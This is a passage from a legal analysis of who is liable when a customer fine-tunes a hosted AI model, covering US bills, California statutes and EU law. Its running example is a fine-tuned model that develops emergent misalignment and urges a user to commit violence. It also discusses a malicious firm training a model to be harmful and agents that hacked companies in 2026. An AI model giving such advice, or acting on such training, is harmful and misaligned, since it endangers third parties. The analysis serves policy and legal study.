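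A right to control something does not always create a duty to control it. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a worker at a franchised restaurant sued Domino's over alleged harassment by her supervisor. Domino's set detailed standards for its franchises, but the California Supreme Court held that those standards did not make it liable, because the franchise owner managed the staff day to day. A provider could similarly argue that it sets standards but its customer runs the assistant.

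The comparison is limited because the worker wanted Domino's held liable for somebody else's wrong, while the neighbour accuses the provider of its own carelessness. The provider also does more than set standards, since it trains the model and generates every answer. If earlier users had complained about the assistant, the provider could not say that its contract prevented it from acting.

AWS has a better argument that it had no right to look for emergent misalignment, because it promises not to access or use a customised model except as needed to run the service or obey the law. But a safety test is arguably part of running a service responsibly, and AWS wrote the promise itself. A company can't reduce its duty to third parties by agreeing with its customer not to inspect the model. A jury could still treat the customer's privacy as a good reason for a less thorough check.

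### Whether banning a use helps the provider

The neighbour would correctly argue that providers ban violent and illegal uses because they expect some customers to try them. This doesn't help him much, because such a ban doesn't show that the provider expected fine-tuning on faulty database code to make a model promote violence. Research available since 2025 gives him much better evidence on that point.

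The ban helps the provider most against the malicious firm. OpenAI prohibits customers from bypassing its safety measures, so a firm that disguised its data has broken a clear rule, and a jury would probably assign it more of the fault. The firm also loses one of its protections, because OpenAI's exclusion of indirect damages does not cover a customer that breaks the rules on use.

In the version where the firm is unaware, the ban on violence helps neither the firm nor the provider much, because the firm was trying to build a coding assistant and did not know it might be breaking such a rule. The provider can still cite its ban on uses that violate other people's rights, which applies regardless of intent, but a ban is a poor substitute for the specific warning the firm needed.

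An unenforced ban can make the provider look more careless. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what careful conduct requires, though not as the legal standard. A provider that prohibits an assistant from encouraging violence but never tests whether it does so has identified a danger and failed to address it.

### Hosts between the developer and the customer

Microsoft and AWS often host models that other companies developed. A firm that fine-tunes one may have to accept the seller's terms as well as the host's, since AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that the seller's licence may apply. AWS's list of services with an output indemnity includes Amazon's own models but not other developers' models on Bedrock, so the firm would have to seek that protection from the developer.

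AWS also promises that the developers of third-party models cannot access a customer's fine-tuned version. The developer therefore couldn't have tested the model that hurt the neighbour, but AWS could have, which helps the developer's defence and weakens AWS's. But developers sometimes see how customers use a model. In June 2026, AWS began requiring customers of certain Anthropic models to let it send their content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

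The host can end up paying more than its share of the fault. Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the firm, 20% to the host and 10% to the developer, and the firm has no money. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, the solvent defendants divide the firm's $1.4 million share in proportion to their own fault. The host would pay about $1.33 million in total and the developer about $667,000.

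A licence can require the host to cover even the developer's share of the damages. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires anyone who uses them to indemnify Meta against claims arising from that use. If that clause covered the neighbour's suit, a company that hosts Llama could have to pay the full $2 million. It would have an indemnity from the bankrupt firm but none from Meta. Microsoft may be in a stronger position with OpenAI's models, because the two companies negotiated their own agreement.

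Many customer indemnities also protect the host's "licensors", which may include the developer. A small firm could owe an indemnity to both the host and the developer for a model that neither warned it about.

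## American bills that would assign liability for modified models

A statute could override the contracts between providers and customers and change what an injured person has to prove. American legislators have proposed several such statutes for AI. The bills differ mainly on whether a customer's fine-tuning relieves the original developer of liability. None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

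Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, although some experts doubt that American law covers AI agents that go wrong on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this policy to cause conflicts over who pays. These conflicts would involve more companies when the model has been fine-tuned.

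### What the developer authorised or anticipated

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) has a detailed rule on modified AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court, so the neighbour would not have to argue over whether a hosted model is a product or a service. He could sue for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is a strict liability claim, which he could bring even if he had never dealt with the developer.

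Under the bill, a developer is not strictly liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". This means a deliberate change by a deployer, who is anyone who uses or operates the system for their own purposes or for others. The change must alter the product's purpose, use, function or design, and must be one "not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" when the product left the developer's control. A change that only reduces risk does not count.

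Almost any fine-tuning job alters the design, because the bill counts fine-tuning and the choice of training data as parts of design. But the provider would have difficulty showing that it did not authorise the change, because it sells fine-tuning, publishes instructions for it, accepts the firm's file and runs the job. Under a separate rule in the bill, a use that the developer intended is not a substantial modification, and fine-tuning is plainly an intended use of a fine-tuning service. If the developer has not specified an intended use, a court would infer one from the developer's target market and how it distributes the product.

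The provider would argue that it authorised fine-tuning in general, not fine-tuning on flawed database code. The same dispute over the level of detail arises with foreseeability, but here the wording favours the neighbour because either authorisation or reasonable anticipation defeats the exemption. A provider that bans attempts to bypass its safety measures has not authorised the malicious firm's fine-tuning job, but since 2025 it has had good reason to anticipate that some customer would try one.

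The phrase about leaving the developer's control is harder to apply. As with New York's common-law rule, a court might decide that the exemption never applies to a hosted model. Or it might use another date, such as the day the developer released the base model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before anybody had discovered emergent misalignment, so a provider would much prefer that date to the day it finished the firm's fine-tuning job. But even in May 2024, OpenAI could anticipate that customers would fine-tune its models, since they were already doing so.

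Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first enacted, used a simpler test, which was whether a deliberate change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Because the statute concerned discrimination, it would not have helped the neighbour. But a test based on new risk does not require deciding when a hosted product leaves anyone's control.

Even if the provider proves a substantial modification, it must still show that the modification "solely" caused the harm. The provider chose the default learning rate, and OpenAI's own research suggests that the harmful character was already latent in the base model. Read literally, "solely" would also defeat the exemption because the user's choice to attack contributed to the harm. I doubt a court would read it that strictly, but a provider with poor checks would struggle to blame the harm entirely on the customer's data.

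The exemption is also limited to strict liability, so the neighbour could still sue over careless design or a missing warning. New York's common-law rule on substantial alterations, by contrast, also bars negligence claims over design.

### Unexpected behaviour as part of the design

The bill's definition of design includes the usual result of the processes used to build a system, "including unexpected skills or behaviors". Emergent misalignment is clearly an unexpected behaviour, so a provider could find it hard to argue that its design was sound and that the violent advice was separate from it.

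It could still dispute the word "usual", since most fine-tuning jobs do not produce a model that urges violence. The neighbour would reply that the court should look at jobs like this one. Based on the published experiments, his case is good if the base model is GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and poor if it is a small open-weight model.

A provider is not liable for a behaviour merely because it counts as part of the design. In a design claim, the neighbour must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Foreseeability therefore still matters, despite the reference to unexpected behaviours. A provider that fine-tuned a model in 2024 keeps most of its defence.

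Design also includes testing and auditing. If the provider never tested the finished model with open-ended questions, the neighbour can claim that it failed to take reasonable care in the design, without having to argue that it ran the service badly. Either the lower learning rate or a better test could be the reasonable alternative.

The bill would also let a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what was wrong, provided the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence cases, and it could help a claimant whose evidence disappeared when the firm deleted the model. The provider would argue that the firm's data was the sole cause, and in the malicious version that argument might well persuade a judge.

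If Congress or a regulator required a safety test, a product that failed to comply would automatically count as defective for the risks the requirement addressed. Compliance would be evidence in the provider's favour, but not a complete defence. If the rule only tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, a provider that complied could still face a claim over harmful advice the model gave unprompted.

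### What happens to the software firm

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it makes a substantial modification to the system, or when it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse is the proximate cause of the harm. If neither applies, and the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court must dismiss the deployer on request.

In the running example, the neighbour's best argument against the provider is that it authorised the fine-tuning. If he wins that argument, the firm made no substantial modification and can ask to leave the case. That result is sensible for an unaware firm, but much less so for a careless one, which escapes because carelessness is not intentional misuse.

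The neighbour has two ways around this. He could argue that the firm is a developer, because that term covers anyone who designs a system and choosing training data is part of designing one. He could also bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. The problem with the first argument is that it would expose even an unaware firm to strict liability, which the deployer rules seem meant to prevent. I think the drafters had in mind a business that buys a finished system, not one that supplies 6,000 training examples.

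The malicious firm could not be dismissed from the case, because training a model to be harmful is intentional misuse of the service. The neighbour would need to show only that this misuse was the proximate cause of his injury. The provider might also be liable for careless checks.

When the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer is liable to the same extent the developer would have been. A company that hosts another developer's model operates it for third parties, which appears to make the host a deployer. For example, Together AI hosts Qwen, a model developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. If an American court had no jurisdiction over Alibaba, Together AI might be liable for defects in a base model it did not build. To reduce this problem, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

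The rule on shared fault needs redrafting because it contradicts itself. When both companies contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. "Jointly and severally" makes each company liable for the whole harm, while "the portion" limits each to its own share. In the example of the $2 million judgment with 30% of the fault on the provider, the provider owes up to $2 million on the first reading and $600,000 on the second. If the firm has no money, the neighbour's recovery depends on which reading the court adopts.

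### Indemnities, caps and arbitration

The AI LEAD Act would prohibit a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from the product. Any such term would be unenforceable. The bill would apply a similar ban to terms and conditions generally.

A cap of one year's fees looks vulnerable, and so does mandatory arbitration, because it keeps the customer out of court.

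The customer's indemnity is harder to classify. The provider would argue that the clause does not limit its liability, since the neighbour can still collect from the provider and the clause only settles who pays in the end. The firm would reply that a promise to repay everything reduces the provider's liability to nothing. It could add that the bill lets a deployer who pays for a developer's fault recover that money from the developer, and that an indemnity from the deployer to the developer waives this right. The firm's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but Congress could have named indemnities in the ban and did not, which favours the provider's reading.

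The research institute LawAI has urged Congress to consider limiting powerful developers' ability to avoid responsibility through indemnification. It also recommends joint and several liability, a clear statement that AI systems are products, and a duty to test for emergent capabilities. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses the first three.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Hawley's office, Durbin argues that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety. Under the bill, claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. According to *Section by Section*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would cover any suit filed after enactment, which could include suits over earlier injuries. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk records that Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined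 as cosponsors in March 2026.

Congress could also adopt the same ideas through Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released in March 2026. One title of the draft has the AI LEAD Act's headings on developers, deployers and unconscionable limits on liability (Office of Sen. Blackburn). The draft would also repeal section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The repeal would remove a defence that was already weak for a fine-tuning provider.

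### Routine fine-tuning as the developer's responsibility

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, offered state legislatures a stricter approach in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that legislators can copy and introduce. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model is its manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model and the alteration is the proximate cause of the harm.

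An alteration counts only if it changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at the last update. The bill's definition also excludes, among other things, "routine fine-tuning", prompt engineering, and any modification that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable.

The unaware firm's job looks routine, because it bought coding examples and trained a coding assistant. The careless firm's job looks the same from outside. If both jobs are routine, the developer cannot use the exception even if nobody could have foreseen the result, so the exclusion goes further than a foreseeability test would. The neighbour would still have to prove that the model was defective, and the court would consider the state of the art at the time, but the developer could not shift all the liability to its customer.

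The developer has a real argument only in the case of the malicious firm, because deliberately training a model to be harmful is hardly routine. But the developer would have to prove that a substantial alteration occurred and was the proximate cause of the harm, and a court would ask whether the developer should have known that its service made such training possible. OpenAI would find this argument hard to make after June 2025, given what its own researchers had written.

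The burden of proof matters because the evidence may be gone. If nobody kept the fine-tuned model, experts may be unable to agree whether the data or the base model caused the advice. Under the AI LEAD Act, the neighbour must still prove his case on the remaining evidence, with some help from the inference of a defect. Under the model bill, the uncertainty counts against a developer that tries to blame an alteration.

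The developer would also have to keep records of its tests and of the model's behaviour for at least six years after deployment or release. If it could not produce them, the court could infer that the missing records would have hurt its case. Microsoft's practice of logging only whether a fine-tuned model passed would be risky under this rule.

The factors a court would consider in deciding whether a model is defective include whether the developer's safeguards were reasonably robust against "removal of safety training through fine-tuning", whether its risk management covered downstream fine-tuning, and whether it tested the model again after fine-tuning. The robustness factor mainly concerns models that stop refusing harmful requests. Retesting could also catch emergent misalignment if the tester asks the right questions. The bill requires testing to be reasonable in scope and rigour, so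 repeating a refusal test might not be enough once research has advanced.

Two other provisions would simplify the neighbour's case. One would treat a model as a product even when customers use it as an online service, and the other would treat its harmful outputs as the product of the model whether or not anyone foresaw them. The argument in *Wilson v. Midway Games* that harmful words are not a product would therefore be little help to a provider.

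Despite the word "frontier" in its title, the bill might cover many ordinary chatbots. Its definition of a developer includes a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the drafters put in brackets so that a state can change it. But the bill also covers anyone who develops, maintains or controls a model that works across two cognitive domains and could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm if it ran without meaningful human control. It excludes models designed and deployed for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, which gives companies a reason to build narrow tools. The assistant in the running example will discuss any topic and would be covered.

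### Who pays under the model bill

Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of harm from a defective model would be jointly and severally liable. Courts would divide the loss based on each company's contribution to the harm and to the defect, its access to information, and how close its actions were to the injury. A customer that never scanned its code contributed to the defect, but the provider knew more about what such code can do to a model.

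Contracts that require others to indemnify a frontier developer would be void. In the $2 million example, a solvent firm would repay the provider $1.4 million instead of the full amount, leaving the provider with the share of the loss attributable to its own conduct. The rule would also give the provider a reason to test the models of rich customers, whose indemnities currently cover its mistakes.

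The wording may leave a gap for hosts. Distributors include companies that host a model, provide access to it through an API, or fine-tune it for resale, and the ban on indemnities protects the supply chain only against frontier developers. If AWS hosts another company's model and a customer's version causes harm, AWS's indemnity from the customer might still be valid if AWS is only a distributor. The neighbour's lawyers, or the customer's, would argue that AWS also "maintains, or controls" the model, which would make it a developer under the bill. I think that argument should succeed against a company that trains and serves the fine-tuned version, but a legislature that wanted this result could name hosts explicitly.

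Meta's Llama licence, which requires users to indemnify Meta, would be a clearer target. Meta is the developer, and a host that paid for the neighbour's injury could seek contribution from Meta.

### Bills for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute (2026) also drafted a strict liability bill for the most serious harms. It covers models with high general capability, including capability gained through fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the definition by releasing a modest model that becomes dangerous after further training. According to a one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the bill would impose joint and several liability, ban forced arbitration, void indemnities and allow six years to sue after discovering the injury. Developers who release open weights would also be responsible.

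The usual justification for strict liability of this kind is that some activities, such as blasting in a city, stay dangerous however carefully people do them. That reasoning makes sense for a model that could help cause a mass disaster, but it does not apply to the neighbour, a single person injured in a beating.

Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would move the law in the opposite direction for harms on a similar scale. It would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would not be liable for a disaster caused by its carelessness, even though it would be under ordinary negligence law.

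The bill's threshold creates a strange incentive when applied to fine-tuning. A provider that carelessly released one customer's harmful model would remain liable to the neighbour for a single beating, but the shield could apply if the same kind of carelessness contributed to the deaths of 100 people. Supporters can answer that no company can insure against unlimited losses and that published safety reports are worth having. Those arguments may justify a cap on liability or a public insurance scheme, but they are weaker reasons for leaving the victims with nothing from the developer.

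### The drafts of autumn 2026

After several AI systems broke into real companies' computers in 2026, members of Congress turned their attention to harm caused by AI agents. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and describes it as an attempt to clarify liability when developers' agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes draft legislation for people harmed by emerging AI systems.

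The neighbour is a third party, the sort of person Trahan wants to help. His claim would be harder to make because a man did the harm and the assistant only talked, whereas an agent that opens a bank account or breaks into a server does the harm itself. For his claim to succeed, the provider would also have to count as the developer of a model that a customer had retrained.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call the liability rules ambitious. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November, and the draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Neither *The strongest AI bills yet* nor *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety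 Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) addresses models that a customer has modified.

A rule about unintended actions could suit emergent misalignment well, because nobody intended the behaviour. It fits less clearly when a malicious firm fine-tunes a model to cause harm. If the rule depends on what the developer intended, the neighbour would still be covered, since the provider did not intend to hurt him. If it depends on what the customer intended, the firm's plan might excuse the provider. A definition should also state whether the base model's developer is liable for every later version, including one that another company trained and hosts. Without a limit, OpenAI could be liable for a fine-tuning job that Microsoft ran and OpenAI could not test.

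The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Jacobs describes it as a minimum standard that states may build on. Hashim and colleagues note that neither this bill nor the two rival frontier bills would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore adopt the Future of Life Institute's rule on routine fine-tuning even if Congress chose a weaker one.

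Hawley has also gone further than the AI LEAD Act on one kind of harm. He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). His call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The neighbour could not use this bill. If a person broke into a database through the assistant's insecure code, the database's owner would probably have trouble using it too, because the assistant made the hacking possible but did not do it.

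### Immunity in return for disclosure

Supporters of limited immunity think the threat of lawsuits makes companies secretive. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares liability (the stick) with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose what they do (the carrot). In principle, immunity would let a company be open about its failures, which would address a fine-tuning provider's fear that testing creates liability.

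Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, used this approach in the RISE Act, which she introduced in June 2025. The bill pairs a liability shield for developers with a duty to be transparent, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Developers must publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model and its performance, and must update both within 30 days. They lose the shield if they are reckless.

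The immunity covers only errors that learned professionals make when using AI in their work, and PYMNTS notes that Lummis limited it to licensed professionals. The text on congress.wiki still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The man who complained about his neighbour was not a doctor treating a patient or a lawyer advising a client, so the provider would get no immunity.

The RISE Act might apply if a hospital trained a hosted model on bad medical advice and a doctor relied on the model and harmed a patient. The Act is based on the idea that a professional who can read about a tool's limits should take responsibility for using it. But the base model's model card doesn't describe the hospital's version. Trading immunity for disclosure makes sense only if the developer must either publish something about what fine-tuning did or lose its immunity for the fine-tuned version.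 Otherwise the patient loses a claim against the developer even though the doctor could read only about the base model.

Another version of the bargain relies on outside testers. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that the nonprofit Fathom has promoted state bills, including California's SB 813, that would offer companies some legal protection if they meet safety standards. Voluntary panels would certify models and applications. For hosted fine-tuning, a panel would have to certify the provider's process, because certifying each of thousands of customers' models would be slow. If that process tested only refusals, the certificate would protect the provider against the claim that its tests were out of date. I think the protection should lapse when researchers publish findings on a new kind of failure and the provider does not respond.

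### Innovation and open weights

Broad liability could make providers stop offering fine-tuning or restrict it to large customers that can pay. Goldman raised much the same concern about the *Garcia* ruling. The concern is more convincing for the Future of Life Institute's model bill than for the AI LEAD Act, because the model bill makes it hard for a developer to blame a customer and cancels the customer's indemnity. Small companies that host open-weight models would be most affected.

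The argument has limits. A provider can raise its price to cover the risk, and auditing a job costs little compared with training. If a provider can't stay in business once it has to pay for the injuries it carelessly causes, people like the neighbour have been subsidising it. That reply is weaker for injuries no test would have prevented, which is a reason to keep some requirement of a defect or carelessness for ordinary harms.

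The case for treating open weights differently is stronger. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that many proposals assume a single company builds a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. Open development often has no such company. Slater reports that open-source developers in California persuaded lawmakers to fix this mismatch in recent bills without giving up their safety aims.

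The model bill has the problem Slater describes. Anyone who publishes a model's weights knows that strangers will fine-tune it, so if the exception leaves out every modification the developer should have known about, it covers very little. A developer could do its best to make the weights safe, lose all contact with the model, and still face a claim years later over what someone in another country trained it to do. The claimant would need to show that the original model was defective, but the developer would have lost its main defence.

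None of this helps a hosted provider much, because it has the control over both the training and the finished model that Slater says lawmakers wrongly imagine companies have. A bill could sensibly have one rule for modifications that the provider runs and another for those that happen outside its control. The AI LEAD Act comes close to this by referring to the developer's control, though probably by accident, and it leaves judges to decide the hosted case.

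### What is already law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would rule out Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Utah has had a similar rule since 2024 for breaches of its consumer-protection laws.

Because AB 316 covers people who modified the AI, neither the firm nor the provider could tell a jury that the model urged violence on its own. The law does not make either of them liable, though. Both may still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. With emergent misalignment, the barred defence is very similar to the permitted argument that nobody could have predicted the data would have this effect, and a competent defence lawyer will easily keep to the permitted one.

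California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any the developer uses for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A provider would probably deny that each customer's small fine-tuning job creates such a version. The neighbour could not use the statute directly, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it. A breach would also be poor evidence that the provider was careless towards him, because the statute is meant to prevent catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

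So for now, his case depends on state tort law almost everywhere, though California has removed one defense. The table applies when the provider also developed the model and the fine-tuning job ran after mid-2025.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Unaware or careless firm | Malicious firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025, not enacted | Provider liable if the neighbour proves his claim, and probably cannot use the modification exemption. Firm may leave the federal case unless it counts as a developer | Firm liable as a developer. Provider also liable if its checks were careless |
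| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Probably similar to the AI LEAD Act, with no section 230 defence after two years | Same |
| Future of Life Institute product liability bill | Model text for states | Provider is the manufacturer, because the job was routine. Firm shares liability if it was a proximate cause | Provider must prove an unforeseeable alteration |
| Future of Life Institute strict liability bill | Model text for states | No effect, harm too small | No effect |
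| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Helps if the provider counts as developer and advice counts as harm by an agent | Same |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Helps if urging violence is an action and the fine-tuned model is the provider's | Also depends on whose intention matters |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by October 2026, not enacted | No effect, no hacking | No effect |
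| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025, not enacted | No immunity, since no licensed professional was involved | Same |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed, not enacted | No immunity, harm too small | Same |
| California AB 316 | In force | Neither company may blame the AI's autonomy. Other defences remain | Same |

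## European Union law: who counts as the manufacturer of a fine-tuned model

If the software firm and the neighbour were in the European Union, the laws that would matter most are the AI Act, which sets out which companies must document and test their models, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which governs who must compensate an injured person. A small firm that fine-tunes a hosted model will almost never take on a model developer's duties under the AI Act, but it can still owe a victim full compensation under the directive, usually alongside the provider.

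### Who must comply with the AI Act

The AI Act also uses the word "provider", but to mean the company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market under its own name. That may not be the company that runs the fine-tuning service. The developer must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but victims receive none of that money.

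The Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model takes on these duties. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier takes them on only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

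For some dense large language models, which use all their weights on every token (a word fragment), the Commission approximates computation as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the firm's 6,000 examples average 500 tokens each, or 3 million in total, and the model is dense, with 100 billion weights. Fine-tuning then takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly two million times more than the fine-tuning takes. The firm would need about 11 billion examples to reach it.

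Choosing a smaller model would not help the firm reach the threshold, because P appears in both estimates and cancels out. A customer crosses the threshold when its data is more than a third as large as the original training data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A third of that training data is 1.1 trillion tokens, roughly 370,000 times the firm's dataset.

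If a customer cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold is about 18,500 times the compute used in the firm's fine-tuning job. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

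A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model may not count as the modifier. The Commission suggests in a footnote to the guidelines that control of the weights may be an important factor when someone fine-tunes a model through an API, and on a hosted service the provider has that control. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that fine-tuning by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If OpenAI fine-tunes its own model for a customer, its existing duties may therefore extend to the result. But if Microsoft fine-tunes a Mistral model for a customer, the job would be far below the threshold, so neither Microsoft nor the customer would take on a developer's duties.

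### Why computation is a poor guide to danger

Betley and colleagues' comparison of secure and insecure code showed that emergent misalignment depends much more on what the training data contains than on how much of it there is. The one-third rule therefore cannot distinguish a harmful fine-tuning job from a harmless one of the same size. The Commission reasoned that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change when a modification exceeds the threshold. Even if that is true, the effects of smaller modifications may also be unpredictable.

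The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could apply the underlying test to a small fine-tuning job. That would probably make no difference here, because a model that urges violence has not gained any capabilities, and systemic risks are by definition specific to the most capable models.

The threshold is a sensible rule for deciding who writes the documentation, because a customer can work it out before starting and it spares thousands of small businesses paperwork that would have done little for the neighbour. The Commission did not design it to decide who pays for an injury, and it would be a bad rule for that purpose. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act and are not legally binding.

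Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", which assesses whether a change introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. They also recommend Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. Engineers often score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. With the factors in that order, an assistant that urges violence might score 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, and one that writes clumsy code 2 × 6 × 2 = 24.

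This is a better test for emergent misalignment, but it works only if the person scanning knows what to look for. A firm unaware of emergent misalignment would list bugs and wrong answers but wouldn't think to include beatings.

Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and the customer test the adapted model in its intended setting. If the base model behaves well, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. For a hosted model, this comparison can show that fine-tuning caused the problem, but both companies took part in the fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg make an exception for developers that fail to warn customers about known limitations, and emergent misalignment has been a known limitation since 2025.

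The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the treatment of modified models. It also describes draft guidelines from May 2026, under which an AI system counts as high-risk if a company presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses such as recruitment. The firm's assistant will discuss any topic, so the firm may need to exclude such uses in its instructions and marketing.

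### Which products the new directive covers

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability on manufacturers for injuries from defective products. Software is a product however a company supplies it, including through the cloud. According to the directive's recitals, introductory text that guides courts but does not bind them, companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers.

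The American dispute over products and services is therefore narrower in Europe, but it remains because the directive still excludes genuine services. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking whether a company makes software available as a tool for users or operates the software itself to deliver a service. By that test, a companion chatbot for consumers is clearly a product, and the firm's assistant probably is too. The provider could argue that running a training job is a service, like repairing a car, but the provider also supplies the resulting model, which the firm's software then uses every day.

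A company that provides a genuine service may still be liable for defective software it builds for that service. The European Law Institute thinks the EU's Court of Justice might apply its ruling in *Veedfald* (2001) to such a company. In that case, a Danish hospital made a defective fluid that another hospital with the same owner used to treat a patient.

Information is not a product either, which gives both companies another argument. In the *Krone* case (2021), a newspaper had printed bad health advice, and the Court of Justice held that this did not make the newspaper a defective product. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that AI companies might rely on *Krone*, but notes that the case was much simpler and did not involve a component. The neighbour can answer with a recital under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop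 unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm, and can argue that a model that recommends violence after fine-tuning on database code has developed such behaviour, which a newspaper cannot do.

The directive covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. GPT-4o came out in 2024, but a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software modification takes effect on the day someone makes it. A fine-tuning job in 2027 could therefore bring an old model under the new rules. OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes to its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, so they will have about four weeks from 9 December to start such a job.

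EU countries must also put the directive into national law by 9 December, and Austria looks certain to miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the public consultation on Austria's bill ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent the bill to parliament by 4 December. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim there may have a weaker claim until parliament acts.

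### Fine-tuning within the manufacturer's control

A person becomes a product's manufacturer by substantially modifying it "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplying it to others. If EU or national safety rules define a substantial modification, courts use that definition. Otherwise the change must meet two conditions:

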